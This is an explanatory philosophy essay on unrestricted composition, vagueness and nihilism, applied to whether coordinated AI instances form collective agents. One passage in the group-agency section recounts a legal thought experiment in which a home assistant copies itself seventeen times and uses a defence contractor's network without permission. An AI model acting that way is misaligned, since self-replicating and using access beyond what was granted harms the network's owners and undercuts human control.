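# Unrestricted composition and the question of which AI collectives are agents

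## Parts, wholes and the argument that any things make up an object

Unrestricted composition, or universalism, is the thesis that any things make up a further object, however scattered or unrelated they are. It belongs to mereology, the philosophical study of parts and wholes. Its defenders usually illustrate it with ordinary objects (the moon and some pennies, a nose and a tower), but it also covers running computers, so it bears on AI systems that work in groups.

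An AI instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is the text and data it has to work with. Suppose ten instances share a task and send each other messages all day. One plans, eight write code, and one checks the code. Ten other instances, on servers around the world, answer unrelated questions and never communicate. Do the ten instances in either case make up one thing?

Most people would probably say that the team makes up one thing, or might, and that the scattered ten do not. A universalist says that both do. Here, *assembly* means any AI instances taken together, whether or not they are organised or make up one thing. If universalism is true, every assembly makes up an object, so being one object cannot be what sets the team apart. We would have to ask instead which of these objects are agents. David Lewis and Theodore Sider, who worked out the best-known argument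 for universalism, and the critics who answered them all took their examples from everyday things. Applying the argument to AI instances goes beyond their texts.

### Parts, fusions and composition

In ordinary English, a part is less than the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* explains that mereologists use the word more broadly and count every object as a part of itself, so a complete list of a cat's parts includes the cat. A *proper* part is any part other than the whole. Two things *overlap* when they have a part in common, as two streets do where they cross.

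An object is a *fusion* of certain things when it has all of them as parts and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. The second condition keeps out anything extra. Van Cleve (2008) explains in *The Moon and Sixpence*, a defence of universalism, why this condition requires only overlap. A fusion of the Eiffel Tower and his nose has rivets among its parts, and a rivet is neither the tower nor the nose, but it overlaps the tower. Likewise, a fusion of ten AI instances has as parts whatever the instances have as parts. It doesn't include the user who types the prompts, because the user is outside all ten.

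Some things *compose* an object when the object is a fusion of them and no two of them overlap. The pearls of a necklace compose it, and so do the atoms, but the pearls and the atoms together do not, because each pearl overlaps its own atoms. The ban on overlap matters a little for AI, since several instances can run on the same chips from the same stored weights, and instances that share hardware may well overlap. Overlapping instances can still have a fusion, but they do not strictly compose it. For simplicity, let each of the twenty instances run on its own machine.

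Formal systems of mereology have included universalism since the early twentieth century. Alfred Tarski's version, as Van Cleve presents it, has two axioms: a part of a part of a thing is itself a part of that thing, and any things at all have exactly one fusion. The second axiom combines universalism, the claim that any things have at least one fusion, with the claim that they have at most one. The latter is the subject of a separate dispute over whether a statue and its clay are two objects or one. If both claims are true, the number of objects grows fast. Three things without parts yield seven objects: the three singles, the three pairs and the triple. In general, *n* such things yield 2ⁿ − 1 objects, so ten instances would yield 1,023 if we treat them as having no parts.

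### When do some things compose something?

Peter van Inwagen made this question famous in a 1987 article and then in his book *Material Beings* (1990), and named it the *special composition question*. An answer has to complete the sentence "some things compose something if and only if …" without merely repeating that they compose something. The possible answers are always, sometimes and never. PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, a list of the questions in a 2020 survey of philosophers, calls these universalism, restrictivism and nihilism.

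According to common sense, things sometimes compose an object and sometimes don't. Iron girders compose the Eiffel Tower, but nothing has just the Eiffel Tower and the Great Pyramid as its parts. Philosophers call this view restricted composition, and it is difficult to say what the restriction is. If things had to touch to compose something, a new object would come into being whenever two people shook hands and vanish when they let go, and a bikini would not be an object because its two pieces don't touch. If things instead had to hold together and move as a unit, a cow and her newborn calf would compose an object, since they stay close and resist separation, yet nobody thinks of them as one thing. Van Cleve borrows this counterexample from Ned Markosian. Van Inwagen proposed that things compose something only when their joint activity constitutes a life. This condition is definite but hard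 to accept, because it implies that cats and people exist but chairs, planets and, presumably, AI systems do not. Markosian concluded that there is no informative condition and that nothing explains why some things compose an object and others don't.

Mereological nihilists hold that things never compose anything. On their view there are no hammers, only particles arranged like a hammer, and people who talk of hammers are talking loosely about the particles. Van Cleve objects that matter might have no smallest particles. If everything has smaller parts without end, and things never compose anything, it is hard to see what would exist.

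Universalism answers "always", meaning that any things make up an object. The standard objection is that the world does not seem to contain an object made of somebody's shirt and the top half of Mars. Lewis replied that people ignore such objects without denying that they exist. Someone who tells the police that a mugger took "all my money" means all the money in the wallet, so the bank balance is not a counterexample. Lewis held that everyday talk about what there is likewise covers only the objects that people have some reason to mention. Daniel Korman, one of the argument's main expositors, has questioned whether people really speak under such a tacit restriction when they count objects. Even if they do, Lewis's reply shows only how universalism could be true without anybody noticing. A reason to believe it has to come from an argument about vagueness.

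### Borderline cases and three accounts of them

A word is vague to the extent that it has *borderline cases*, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall. Measuring him more exactly or thinking more about what "tall" means will not settle whether he is tall. The entry adds that "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases too. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins.

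Vague words give rise to an ancient puzzle. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. It appears to follow that a million grains do not make a heap either. A *sorites series* (from the Greek *soros*, heap) is a chain of cases running from one where a word clearly applies to one where it clearly does not. Each case differs only slightly from its neighbours in whatever determines whether the word applies.

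A *precisification* of a vague word is one permissible way of making it exact. "Tall" might mean "at least 1.79 metres" or "at least 1.81 metres", and both fit ordinary use. A precisification has to respect the clear cases, so "at least one metre" is not permissible. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts supervaluationism, the epistemic theory and the degree theory among the most popular accounts of borderline cases.

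Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true when it is true on every precisification, false when it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "He is tall", said of the man of 1.8 metres, is neither true nor false, but "Either he is tall or he is not" is true because it holds wherever one draws the line. The premise in the heap puzzle that no single grain makes the difference is then false. Every precisification has some grain that makes the difference, so it is true that there is such a grain, even though no particular grain does so on all of them.

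Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries but that people cannot find out where they lie. On their view, there is a smallest height that counts as tall. On Timothy Williamson's version, the way speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but through so many small habits, combined so obscurely, that nobody could work out where it is. This keeps classical logic intact, with every sentence either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) objects that the theory seems to multiply mysteries, since the boundary, the full pattern of use and the rule by which use fixes the boundary all appear to be unknowable.

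On the degree theory, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and "he is tall" may be true to degree 0.5. Suppose the truth of "this is a heap" falls evenly from 1 to 0 as somebody removes grains in a thousand steps. On a common way of assigning degrees to "if" sentences, each premise of the form "if this is a heap, so is the next" is then true to degree 0.999. Each premise seems true by itself, but the small shortfalls add up over the thousand steps, so the conclusion is true to degree 0.

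### The argument from vagueness

Lewis put forward the argument for universalism in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), and Sider developed it in an article of 1997 and a book of 2001. Korman (2010), in *The Argument from Vagueness*, reconstructs it in four premises and a conclusion, which in slightly different words run:

1. If universalism is false, there can be a sorites series for composition, that is, a chain of very similar cases from one where some things clearly compose nothing to one where they clearly compose something.
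2. Every such series contains either borderline cases of composition or a sharp cut-off.
3. There cannot be borderline cases of composition.
4. There cannot be sharp cut-offs in composition.
5. So universalism is true.

The reasoning is valid. If universalism were false, there could be a series that would have to contain one of two things, but it can contain neither.

Korman illustrates the argument with a hammer. At the start the handle and the head lie apart on a bench, and someone who believes in restricted composition says that they compose nothing. At the end the head sits firmly on the handle, and they compose a hammer. The head slides on and the fit tightens over a long series of moments, each almost exactly like the one before. Either it is unsettled for some stretch of the series whether the two compose anything, or a new object appears at an exact moment. Premises 3 and 4 rule out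 both, so the handle and the head must have composed something all along, even on the bench, unless the finished hammer does not exist either. The same reasoning applies to the ten unrelated instances if somebody opens channels between them one at a time.

Premise 3 looks false at first. Why should composition not be vague, when baldness and redness are? The answer turns on counting. To keep the count small, Korman supposes that the handle and the head have no parts of their own and that the world contains nothing else, except whatever the two compose. Now stop halfway. If it is unsettled whether they compose something, it is unsettled whether the world contains two concrete objects or three. But one can say "there are exactly two concrete objects" in the bare vocabulary of logic plus one predicate, C for "concrete":

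∃x ∃y (Cx ∧ Cy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Cz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

In English, the sentence means that there is a concrete thing, there is another, and every concrete thing is one or the other. If vagueness leaves this sentence without a settled truth value, some expression in it ought to be vague, but it is hard to find one. "And", "or", "if" and "is the same as" all look exact. "Concrete" is the most likely candidate, but it is there only to exclude numbers, sets and the like, which would otherwise make every count infinite. One can replace it with a list of conditions: not a number, not a set, not a proposition, and so on. The argument works only if no entry on that list has borderline cases.

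That leaves "there is" and "every", which logicians call quantifiers. Everyday uses of them are often vague because speakers tacitly restrict them with vague words ("everybody was at the party"). The sentence about two objects uses them without any restriction, and Lewis thought unrestricted quantifiers plainly could not be vague. He took vagueness to be semantic indecision. "The outback" is vague because there are many regions with slightly different borders, and nobody has chosen one of them as the official referent. Lewis asked what the rival meanings of an unrestricted "there is" would be.

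Sider (2003), in *Against Vague Existence*, turns Lewis's question into an argument. The precisifications of "bald" are easy to describe. They are sets of people, each with a slightly different limit on the number of hairs, and a borderline man belongs to some of these sets and not to others. Sider argues that "there is" can't be treated the same way. One precisification would have to cover an object composed of the handle and the head, and another would have to leave it out. But anyone who says that there is an object the second leaves out has already said that the object exists, which was supposed to be unsettled. Sider also argues from the nature of meaning. When several candidate meanings fit the use of a word equally well, and one matches a real division in nature far better than the rest, the word has that meaning and is not vague. He claims that existence is such a division. Both arguments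 assume that vagueness always comes from a choice among precisifications, an assumption Sider says he is not defending.

Premise 4 rests on the idea that a cut-off in composition would have no explanation. There would be two objects at one moment and three at the next, while the only other difference would be that two atoms were a fraction of a nanometre closer together. That difference is too small to explain a new object, and it seems odd for a fact about composition to have no explanation. An epistemicist might ask why this is worse than a sharp boundary for "bald". Korman's discussion suggests a reply. The existence of a property such as having 100,000 hairs or fewer is not arbitrary. If "bald" happens to pick out that property and not the one with a limit of 99,999, the arbitrariness is only in what a word means, whereas a cut-off in composition would make it arbitrary which objects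 exist.

The argument implies that there is an object at every point in the series, but it leaves open what kind of object it is. It is therefore compatible with any amount of vagueness in terms like "fishing rod" and "hammer". Van Cleve applies it to a hook, a line and a pole lying in separate bins in a hardware shop, and concludes that they already compose something, though not yet a fishing rod. He also states the conclusion more cautiously than Korman does, as "always or never", and relies on a separate argument to rule out "never". On that weaker conclusion, either both groups of ten AI instances make up an object or neither does.

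### The premises that critics deny

Nihilists deny premise 1. If nothing ever composes anything, universalism is false, but no series can lead from a case without composition to a case with it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider himself has since become a nihilist.

Some critics of premise 3 say that the unrestricted quantifiers are vague. On their view, "there is" has a liberal precisification, on which the half-assembled hammer counts as existing, and a conservative one, on which it does not. They must describe the difference without admitting an extra object. One proposal is that, on the liberal reading, "there is something composed of the handle and the head" requires only that the handle and the head exist. Sider objects that this requirement concerns only those two things, not a third. He does not claim to have ruled out every version of the strategy. Other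 critics accept borderline composition but locate the vagueness somewhere other than in the word "exists".

Premise 4 has more opponents. Markosian accepts sharp cut-offs and denies that they need an explanation. On his view, at some point one atom makes the difference between a chair and no chair. Others look for a cut-off that can be explained. If consciousness is never borderline and conscious beings are the only composite objects, then composition begins exactly where consciousness does. The hammer is then not a real example of a series, because there are no hammers. Korman reports that John Hawthorne has defended this position but does not endorse it.

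Two further critics attack the premise that if composition is restricted, it is sometimes vague. They call this the argument's first premise, but Korman numbers the premises differently. It follows from his premises 1, 2 and 4 together, so anyone who rejects it but keeps premise 2 has to reject 1 or 4.

Merricks (2005), in *Composition and Vagueness*, begins by doubting that the series must exist. A gradual series makes a sharp change implausible only if it varies the thing that settles the matter. The hormone DHT, for example, helps to cause baldness, but a man's hair settles whether he is bald. In a line of men with slowly rising DHT levels, it would therefore not be strange for a bald man to stand next to one with a full head of hair. Most believers in restricted composition do not claim to know what settles whether things compose something, so they need not grant that it varies by small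 degrees.

Merricks begins his main argument by imagining that every composite object whistles, single particles are silent, and whistling is never a borderline matter. Anyone going through the series of cases would then hear exactly where composition begins, and the cut-off would not seem arbitrary. Merricks thinks that restricted composition needs some feature that marks composites as whistling does in this example. If a composite were nothing more than its parts in a certain arrangement, it would make no sense to grant that the parts are so arranged and then ask whether they compose anything. So each composite must have some feature that does not reduce to its parts, and if existence cannot be vague, neither can that feature. He proposes the power to cause something that the parts working together do not cause. He thinks conscious people have such a power. It is much less clear that a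 hammer does, so this defence of restricted composition may imply that people exist but tools do not.

Smith (2006), in *The Vagueness Argument for Mereological Universalism*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Lewis and Sider assume that any restriction on composition must depend on features people notice, such as closeness, cohesion and joint action, all of which come in degrees. Smith finds no good reason to believe this. People may treat cohesion as evidence that some things compose an object even if composition doesn't depend on cohesion. The real condition might be exact and set by the basic properties of nature, and if existence cannot be vague, the condition for a new object to exist should be exact.

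Believers in restricted composition can accept premise 3, that composition is never vague. Lewis and Sider infer that composition is unrestricted, but their critics can infer instead that there must be a sharp cut-off. The choice depends on whether a sharp cut-off is harder to believe in than an object made of a nose and the Eiffel Tower. Smith accepts the cut-off and argues that it is not arbitrary, since a new object comes into existence there, but neither he nor Merricks says where it lies.

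Korman concludes that every way of resisting the argument requires some commitment beyond those of the usual theories of vague words, and he leaves readers to decide whether any of them is better than accepting the strange fusions. In 2010 he described universalism as widely accepted among metaphysicians. He does not accept it himself, and in his last footnote he asserts, without argument, that there is vague existence.

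## From "does the collective exist?" to "is it an agent?"

If composition is unrestricted, the team of ten AI instances and the ten unrelated ones each make up an object, and an argument about collective agency follows:

1. Every assembly of AI instances has a fusion.
2. So the answer to "do these compose something?" is yes, however the instances are arranged.
3. An answer that never varies with arrangement cannot separate a coordinated team from a random assortment.
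4. People ask about collective agency in order to separate the two.
5. So their question is not whether the instances compose something, but which fusions are agents.

None of the philosophers discussed so far states this argument. It combines their thesis about composition with the question of whether groups can act, which comes from a different literature.

Premise 1 claims less than it may seem to. In *The Moon and Sixpence*, Van Cleve says that anyone who accepts that there is an aggregate of the moon and some pennies already agrees with him, even if the aggregate doesn't strike them as much of a thing, because it "need only be there". He adds that such aggregates exist for as long as their parts do, no matter how anyone rearranges them, which Step 2 relies on. If the team of ten loses its message channels overnight, the same fusion still exists in the morning.

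Step 3 applies to any test. A pregnancy test that came out positive for everybody would be useless, even though it would be right about every pregnant woman. Step 4 is about the purpose of the question and leaves the answer open. Every assembly might be an agent on some very thin notion of agency, but that would be a surprising discovery about agency, whereas universalists already know that every assembly has a fusion.

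Only the negative half of step 5 strictly follows. The positive half also requires the assumption that a collective agent, if there is one, is the fusion of its members rather than something the fusion constitutes, as clay may constitute a statue.

### How cheap a fusion is

A fusion of partless instances can include or leave out each instance, but it must include at least one, so *n* instances have 2ⁿ − 1 fusions. That is 7 fusions for three instances, 1,023 for ten and about 1.7 × 10³⁶¹ for 1,200, counting each single instance as a fusion.

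The count is the same whether or not the instances ever exchange a message. Together, the team and the ten unrelated instances have 1,048,575 fusions, of which 184,756 contain ten instances each. Those include the team, the unrelated ten, and 184,754 mixtures, such as the team's planner with nine of the unrelated instances. A universalist has to say that they all exist in the same sense.

Anyone who knows that the instances exist, and that universalism is true, learns nothing more on hearing that they have a fusion. This is the only sense in which the argument about agency requires the fusion's existence to be trivial.

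Lewis held that fusions are ontologically innocent, meaning that someone who already believes in the parts takes on no further commitment by believing in the whole. In *Parts of Classes* (1991), he argued that a fusion of cats is nothing over and above the cats, because it just is them. *Manyism as Mereologicism* (Trueman and Thunder, 2025) describes the intuition behind this view as widespread.

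Van Inwagen objected that philosophers who use the phrase "nothing over and above" never explain what it means. Bennett (2009), in *Composition, Colocation, and Metaontology*, quotes his complaint and adds that believers in tables do not think a table is identical to its particles. Ten cats are ten things and their fusion is one, so it is hard to see how the fusion could be the cats. Lewis defended only an analogy between composition and identity. Things left off an inventory still exist, so it would not help to defend the phrase by saying that a sensible inventory lists the cats or their fusion but never both, just as a shoe shop does not list its pairs of shoes and then each shoe again.

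This dispute matters to anyone deciding whether to believe universalism, since philosophers nearly always count parsimony in a theory's favour, as the abstract of *Mereological nihilism* (2017) notes. It matters much less to the argument about agency, because the unrelated ten have a fusion just as the team does. Even if accepting fusions makes a theory much less parsimonious, that does not help to tell the two groups apart.

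Finally, "cheap" can mean that a fusion doesn't explain anything. Suppose the team finishes its program and somebody asks why the other ten instances produced nothing similar. The team's fusion can't explain the difference, because the other ten have a fusion too. The team's plan, messages and checking explain it.

The fusion itself may still do something. Merricks argued that a baseball would be causally redundant when a window breaks, because its particles, acting together, are already enough to break it. Bennett thinks that believers in baseballs can resist this argument if they hold that the baseball must exist whenever the particles are suitably arranged. A universalist who accepts her reply can say that the team's fusion wrote the program. But the fusion succeeded because of how its parts are arranged, rather than because it exists.

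### Two readings of "there is a collective agent here"

Let *aa* stand for the ten instances taken together. The doubled letter marks a plural term, which refers to several things at once and not to a set or a whole. Let Fu(x, aa) mean "x is a fusion of aa", and let Ax mean "x is an agent". Somebody who says "there is a collective agent here" may have either of two claims in mind:

∃x Fu(x, aa)

∃x (Fu(x, aa) ∧ Ax)

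The upper formula means that something is a fusion of these instances. The lower one means that something is a fusion of these instances and is an agent. Taken literally, the English sentence has the stronger meaning, but people often argue about it as if the weaker one were at stake. One person says that there is really something there, a system with a life of its own. Another says that there is no such thing, only a number of programs. A universalist thinks that the second speaker is wrong about what exists and may still be right that there is no collective agent, because the fusion may exist without being one:

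∃x (Fu(x, aa) ∧ ¬Ax)

For a universalist, then, all the disagreement is over A. If any things have at most one fusion, as Tarski's second axiom implies, we can drop the quantifier and ask whether *the* fusion of these instances is an agent.

An engineer who looks through the logs of the unrelated ten might say that there is nothing there but a lot of bots. This sounds true, but it seems false if universalism is right, because the fusion of the bots is there too. Lewis would treat the remark like the mugging victim's "all my money", because the engineer is talking only about the things that matter for running the system, and the fusion is not one of them.

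Korman had already raised doubts about this defence in *Unrestricted composition and restricted quantification* (2007), where he finds remarkably little evidence that ordinary speakers leave strange fusions out of what they are talking about. He also thinks the defence looks hopeless against a more fundamental conflict between universalism and people's intuitions. If he is right and universalism is true, an engineer who really means to speak of everything says something false.

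But the engineer may well be restricting the remark to agents instead, just as people who say "There was nobody in the building" are usually talking only about people. If "there is" covers only agents, then "there is a fusion of these instances" means that some agent is a fusion of them, which turns the upper formula into the lower one. "There is nothing there but a lot of bots" then means that no agent is there apart from the bots. That is presumably true of the unrelated ten, but it is false of the team if the team is an agent. An engineer who means this need not have any opinion about fusions.

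### Whether instances can be parts

Premise 1 depends on universalism applying to AI instances. Korman states universalism as a claim about objects, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as a claim about material objects. It is not obvious that a running copy of a model is either.

One can take an instance to be the hardware that runs it, including the part of memory that holds its context. The instance is then a material object, but perhaps not the same one for long. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a single conversation with a language model can jump between many chips in different parts of the world. At every moment there will be a fusion of the hardware then running the ten instances, but it may be a different fusion a second later. Perdurantists, who think that a lasting object has earlier and later parts just as it has left and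 right ones, can deal with this by identifying the instance with a fusion of all the hardware that runs it, taking each piece only for the time it does so. They then need a universalism that covers things existing at different times.

Shared hardware causes more trouble. Leaving the memory aside, suppose instance A runs on chips 1 and 2, instance B on chips 2 and 3, and instance C on chips 1 and 3. Any two instances share a chip, so strictly the three instances can have a fusion but cannot compose it. The three chips do not overlap, so universalism guarantees an object that they compose, and in classical mereology that object is also a fusion of A, B and C. Premise 1 still holds, as long as "compose" in step 2 means only "have a fusion".

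A and B together take up chips 1, 2 and 3, as do B and C, A and C, and all three instances. If any things have at most one fusion, these four assemblies have the same one, so there are four fusions rather than the seven the formula gave. Now suppose A and B work together closely while C answers a question about gardening. The fusion of A and B is also the fusion of A, B and C, so if one is an agent, the other is too, even though C plays no part in the work. In practice, the two fusions would probably differ, but only by the small amount of hardware that stores C's context.

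Alternatively, we can treat an instance as a process, the series of computations itself. Two processes can run on the same chip without sharing parts, much as two conversations can take place in the same room. Both instances read the same stored weights, but each reading is a separate event. If instances understood this way do not overlap, every assembly again has its own fusion.

Universalism must then cover processes. It already does under Tarski's axiom, which applies to any things at all. The argument from vagueness is less straightforward because it relies on counting only concrete things, and the list of exclusions that stands in for "concrete" may or may not include processes. If processes are not on the list, the argument should work for them much as it does for hammers. If they are on the list, the argument does not show that processes have fusions, and it also requires a precise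 boundary between what counts as a process and what doesn't.

If "instance" meant something that exists without running, such as a model's weights and a saved conversation considered purely as information, an instance would be abstract, and an argument about concrete objects would not apply to it. A running copy is at least not abstract in that way. Premise 1 therefore requires universalism to hold only within the category that running copies belong to, whether that is hardware or processes, and not for combinations of concrete and abstract things.

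### The same argument for nihilists

Someone who doubts that all these fusions exist cannot escape the argument just by rejecting universalism. A nihilist, such as Sider (2013) in *Against Parthood*, answers "do these compose something?" with no for both the team and the unrelated ten, which fails to distinguish them just as the universalist's yes does. Van Cleve's cautious version of the argument from vagueness, which concludes that composition happens always or never, is therefore enough for the negative half of step 5, without a separate case against nihilism.

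Nihilists still want to say something true about the team. The standard technique comes from van Inwagen's *Material Beings*. Van Inwagen was not strictly a nihilist, but he too denied that chairs and tables exist. He paraphrased "Some chairs are heavier than some tables" roughly as "There are some things arranged chairwise and some things arranged tablewise, and the former are heavier than the latter." The paraphrase is about particles, many at a time, and not about any chair. Van Inwagen claimed that the two sentences describe the same fact, but not that they express the same proposition.

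The technique depends on predicates that things satisfy together rather than individually. Bennett's example is people writing a play together. Nobody infers that some further entity is doing the writing. A nihilist can likewise say that the ten instances are arranged agentwise, or that they are jointly an agent. If J means "are jointly an agent", the claim is J(aa), which contains no quantifier that would commit the nihilist to a whole.

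"Arranged agentwise" and "jointly an agent" suit slightly different kinds of nihilist. On Bennett's account, revisionary nihilists hold that "there is a toaster in my kitchen" is strictly false but corresponds to a truth about particles. Hermeneutic nihilists hold that the sentence is true because it never implied that a composite object exists. A revisionary nihilist would presumably say that the instances are arranged agentwise but that, strictly speaking, there is no collective agent. A hermeneutic nihilist could say that there is a collective agent, meaning only that the instances are jointly an agent. Bennett considers the difference between the two positions purely verbal.

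On the hardware view, an AI instance is itself a composite, so a nihilist should not believe in instances either. Bennett raises a similar point about biology. To say that an organism is multicellular, a nihilist has to describe particles arranged into cells, and the cells arranged into an organism. Describing an AI team would likewise require particles arranged chipwise, then instancewise, then agentwise. Nihilists can say this, for example with quantifiers that range over groups of groups, but doing so complicates their theory. Bennett therefore doubts that nihilism is the simpler view, because it has fewer objects than its rivals but needs more properties, or at least more predicates.

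Whatever apparatus nihilists use, they still have to say which instances are arranged agentwise. Van Inwagen rejected the in-between answers to his question about composition partly because he found them arbitrary. Bennett answers that a nihilist faces a closely related question, "when, if ever, are some things arranged F-wise?", with the same threat of arbitrariness. McGrath's *No Objects, No Problem?* makes a similar point about puzzles in general. Where someone who believes in composites may have to decide which of several conflicting sentences is false, a nihilist may still have to decide which of them fails to get the facts right.

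The universalist asks which fusions are agents, and the nihilist asks which instances are arranged agentwise. To answer, both have to look at who sends messages to whom, whether there is a shared plan, and what happens when one instance makes a mistake. The nihilist may even depend on the universalist's question, since it is hard to explain "arranged agentwise" without some idea of what a single agent is like. Bennett concludes that there is little justification for believing either side in the dispute over composite objects. If she is right, it is fortunate that we can study collective agency without first settling that dispute.

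### Restricted composition

The common-sense view, that things sometimes compose an object and sometimes don't, is a more serious problem for the argument. If that view is right, Premise 1 is false unless every assembly happens to meet the condition for composition. Whether the instances compose something is then a real question, and the answer may depend on how they are arranged.

Even if composition is restricted, the collectives that exist may not be the ones that are agents. Suppose that things compose an object only if they hold together and move as a unit. Ten unrelated instances on machines bolted into one rack would then compose an object, but a closely coordinated team spread over three continents would not. Requiring contact has a similar problem. *The Moon and Sixpence* points out that the Eiffel Tower and a nose are not in contact, but the tower, the nose and a corridor of air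 between them are. Similarly, ten machines in different cities are not in contact, but the machines and the cables between them are, even if nothing useful passes along the cables. Under either condition, we would still have to ask separately which assemblies are agents.

Van Inwagen's condition, that the activity of the parts constitute a life, again gives the same answer for every assembly of AI instances. If no such assembly is alive, none of them composes anything, and the argument works in the nihilist's form. The argument requires only that composition among AI instances not depend on coordination, so it works even if composition is restricted elsewhere.

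That requirement fails if the condition for composition is itself a kind of unity that a team has and a random assortment lacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views that allow this, called *series-style* answers, on which different kinds of things compose under different conditions. For example, bricks may compose a house when they are cemented together, while people cemented together compose nothing. Such an answer could include a clause on which AI instances compose something if and only if they coordinate to pursue a common task. Van Inwagen objected that answers of this form conflict with the principle that a part of a part is a part of the whole, though later writers have argued that they need not. If such a clause were true, "does the collective exist?" would be a good way to ask whether the instances form a team, and step 5 would not follow.

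How close existence then comes to agency depends on the kind of unity. A thermostat's parts work together and so, presumably, do the parts of a clock, but few people would call a clock an agent. If ordinary working-together is enough for composition, then being one object is necessary for being a collective agent but not sufficient, and there are two questions to answer. If the condition is that the instances are jointly an agent, the two readings of "there is a collective agent here" come to the same thing:

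∃x Fu(x, aa) ↔ ∃x (Fu(x, aa) ∧ Ax)

Merricks's demand that a composite have a causal power of its own goes some way in this direction.

Making existence depend on coordination would protect the common-sense idea that a team is one thing and a random assortment is not. But coordination comes in degrees, so anyone who takes this view has to face the argument from vagueness again, now applied to a series of cases in which message channels open one at a time. Merricks and Smith might accept a sharp boundary, but they would then expect a more exact condition than "coordinates in pursuit of a common task" appears to be. Universalists and nihilists can accept that coordination comes in degrees, because on their views it never determines what exists.

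### What group-agency theorists were asking

Philosophers who write about group agency may find this argument beside the point. They were asking whether a committee or a company can believe things, want things and act, not whether it has a fusion, so the argument only leads metaphysicians to a question that others were already discussing.

The complaint is largely fair. In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting begins by remarking that people often ask whether a group of cooperating agents is an agent in its own right. He separates this from the question of whether the group is an *entity* in its own right. He argues that groups are entities on the same footing as individuals, but are not agents, because their intentional properties (such as beliefs and aims) all reduce to the properties of their members.

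Lawyers, too, can ask about agency without first asking whether a collective exists. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve somebody's internet connection and, with the help of other systems, ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. They ask how many AI actors the story contains. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen. If each is treated as partless, unrestricted composition gives them 262,143 fusions, but Arbel and colleagues don't need that number. They are looking for stable units with coherent goals, because a penalty can deter only something whose goals it frustrates.

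The argument still rules out two hasty ways of settling the question. One is to argue that a collective cannot be an agent because only the individual instances exist. If universalism is true, the collective exists too. If nihilism is true, it doesn't, but neither does any other composite, including a human body, so this is no special reason to doubt that collectives are agents. The other is to treat the fact that the collective is a real object, with a location and effects in the world, as progress towards showing that it is an agent. For a universalist, the unrelated ten also make up a real object with a location and effects.

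Questions that aren't about existence can be just as serious. David Manley's introduction to *Metametaphysics* describes how Jonathan Schaffer takes it as obvious that numbers and wholes exist and asks instead which things are basic and which depend on others. Botting similarly accepts that groups can exist but denies that they are agents, although by "entity" he means something more demanding than a fusion. He holds that terms for groups refer provided that people can manipulate the groups, and it is unclear whether anyone can manipulate the ten unrelated instances except by dealing with each one separately. A universalist would accept that the group exists even if that condition isn't met. Botting's case against group agents would then rest entirely on his claim that a group's intentional properties reduce to those of its members.

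## Whether the fusion is the thing that acts

Anyone who moves from "does the collective exist?" to "is it an agent?" assumes that a group agent, a whole that consists of several agents and is itself an agent, is the fusion of its members. The group agent might instead be a different thing that the fusion constitutes, as many philosophers think a lump of clay constitutes a statue. If somebody squashes the statue, the lump survives and the statue does not. By Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things have all the same properties, the two cannot be identical, even though they shared a location and all their matter.

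Universalism guarantees only that the atoms in the clay have at least one fusion. The lump is such a fusion, so universalism could be true even if there were no statues. Likewise, the ten coordinated instances have a fusion, but that doesn't settle whether the fusion constitutes a team. Perhaps coordinated instances constitute a further thing and unrelated ones do not. "Does the collective exist?" would then have different answers in the two cases, so it would be worth asking after all.

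### A swarm that replaces its members

Suppose a company runs a swarm of ten instances to maintain a large program. Every hour it shuts down all ten and starts ten new ones on other machines. The new instances read the notes the old ones left and carry on with the same plan, so the company says one swarm has worked on the program all day. Over 24 hours, 240 instances take part, none for more than an hour.

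The swarm that is working at 12:30 is still working at 1:30, but the fusion of the ten instances running at 12:30 is not. If an instance is a process, those ten have ended, and their fusion has presumably ended with them. If an instance is the hardware that runs it, the fusion still exists, but it is ten idle machines. Either way, the swarm has a property the fusion lacks, so by Leibniz's law the two are not identical.

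Theorists of group agency generally expect groups to survive changes in membership. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, reports that Christian List and Philip Pettit, two leading writers on the subject, require any group agent to be able to do so. Lewis-Martin largely agrees, and compares groups to organisms. A rock lasts as long as its parts stick together, whereas an organism stays alive by replacing its matter. Apple did not change fundamentally when Steve Jobs died.

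Nihilists can't avoid the problem by rejecting fusions. Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, describes a widely accepted argument that a group cannot be its members taken together, because the same group can have different members at different times and could have had different members from the start. A nihilist who says at half past twelve that "these ten instances are jointly an agent" is talking about those ten, and an hour later would have to be talking about ten others.

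Ordinary objects raise the same difficulty. Koslicki (2008), in *Ordinary Objects as Mereological Sums*, argues that standard mereology is the wrong theory for them. She discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a toy house built from wooden Tinkertoy pieces. Someone can replace a piece and still have the same house, but a fusion in standard mereology can't change its parts, because the theory makes no allowance for time.

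Perdurantists can solve this by giving the house temporal parts. The house loses a piece when an earlier part of it contains the piece and a later part does not. On this view, the swarm can be the fusion of all 240 instances, and universalism guarantees that this fusion exists, as long as it applies to things that exist at different times. If we count each instance as partless, universalism also guarantees about 1.8 × 10⁷² other fusions, and we can still ask which of them are agents.

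Thomson called the doctrine of temporal parts "a crazy metaphysic" because she thought it implied that matter keeps coming into existence from nothing. Her complaint, as Koslicki presents it, is about ordinary material objects, not events like football games. If AI instances are processes, they are more like football games than houses, and nobody is surprised that a game has a first and second half. So temporal parts may be easier to accept for a swarm than for a toy house, though some will find it odd to call a process an agent.

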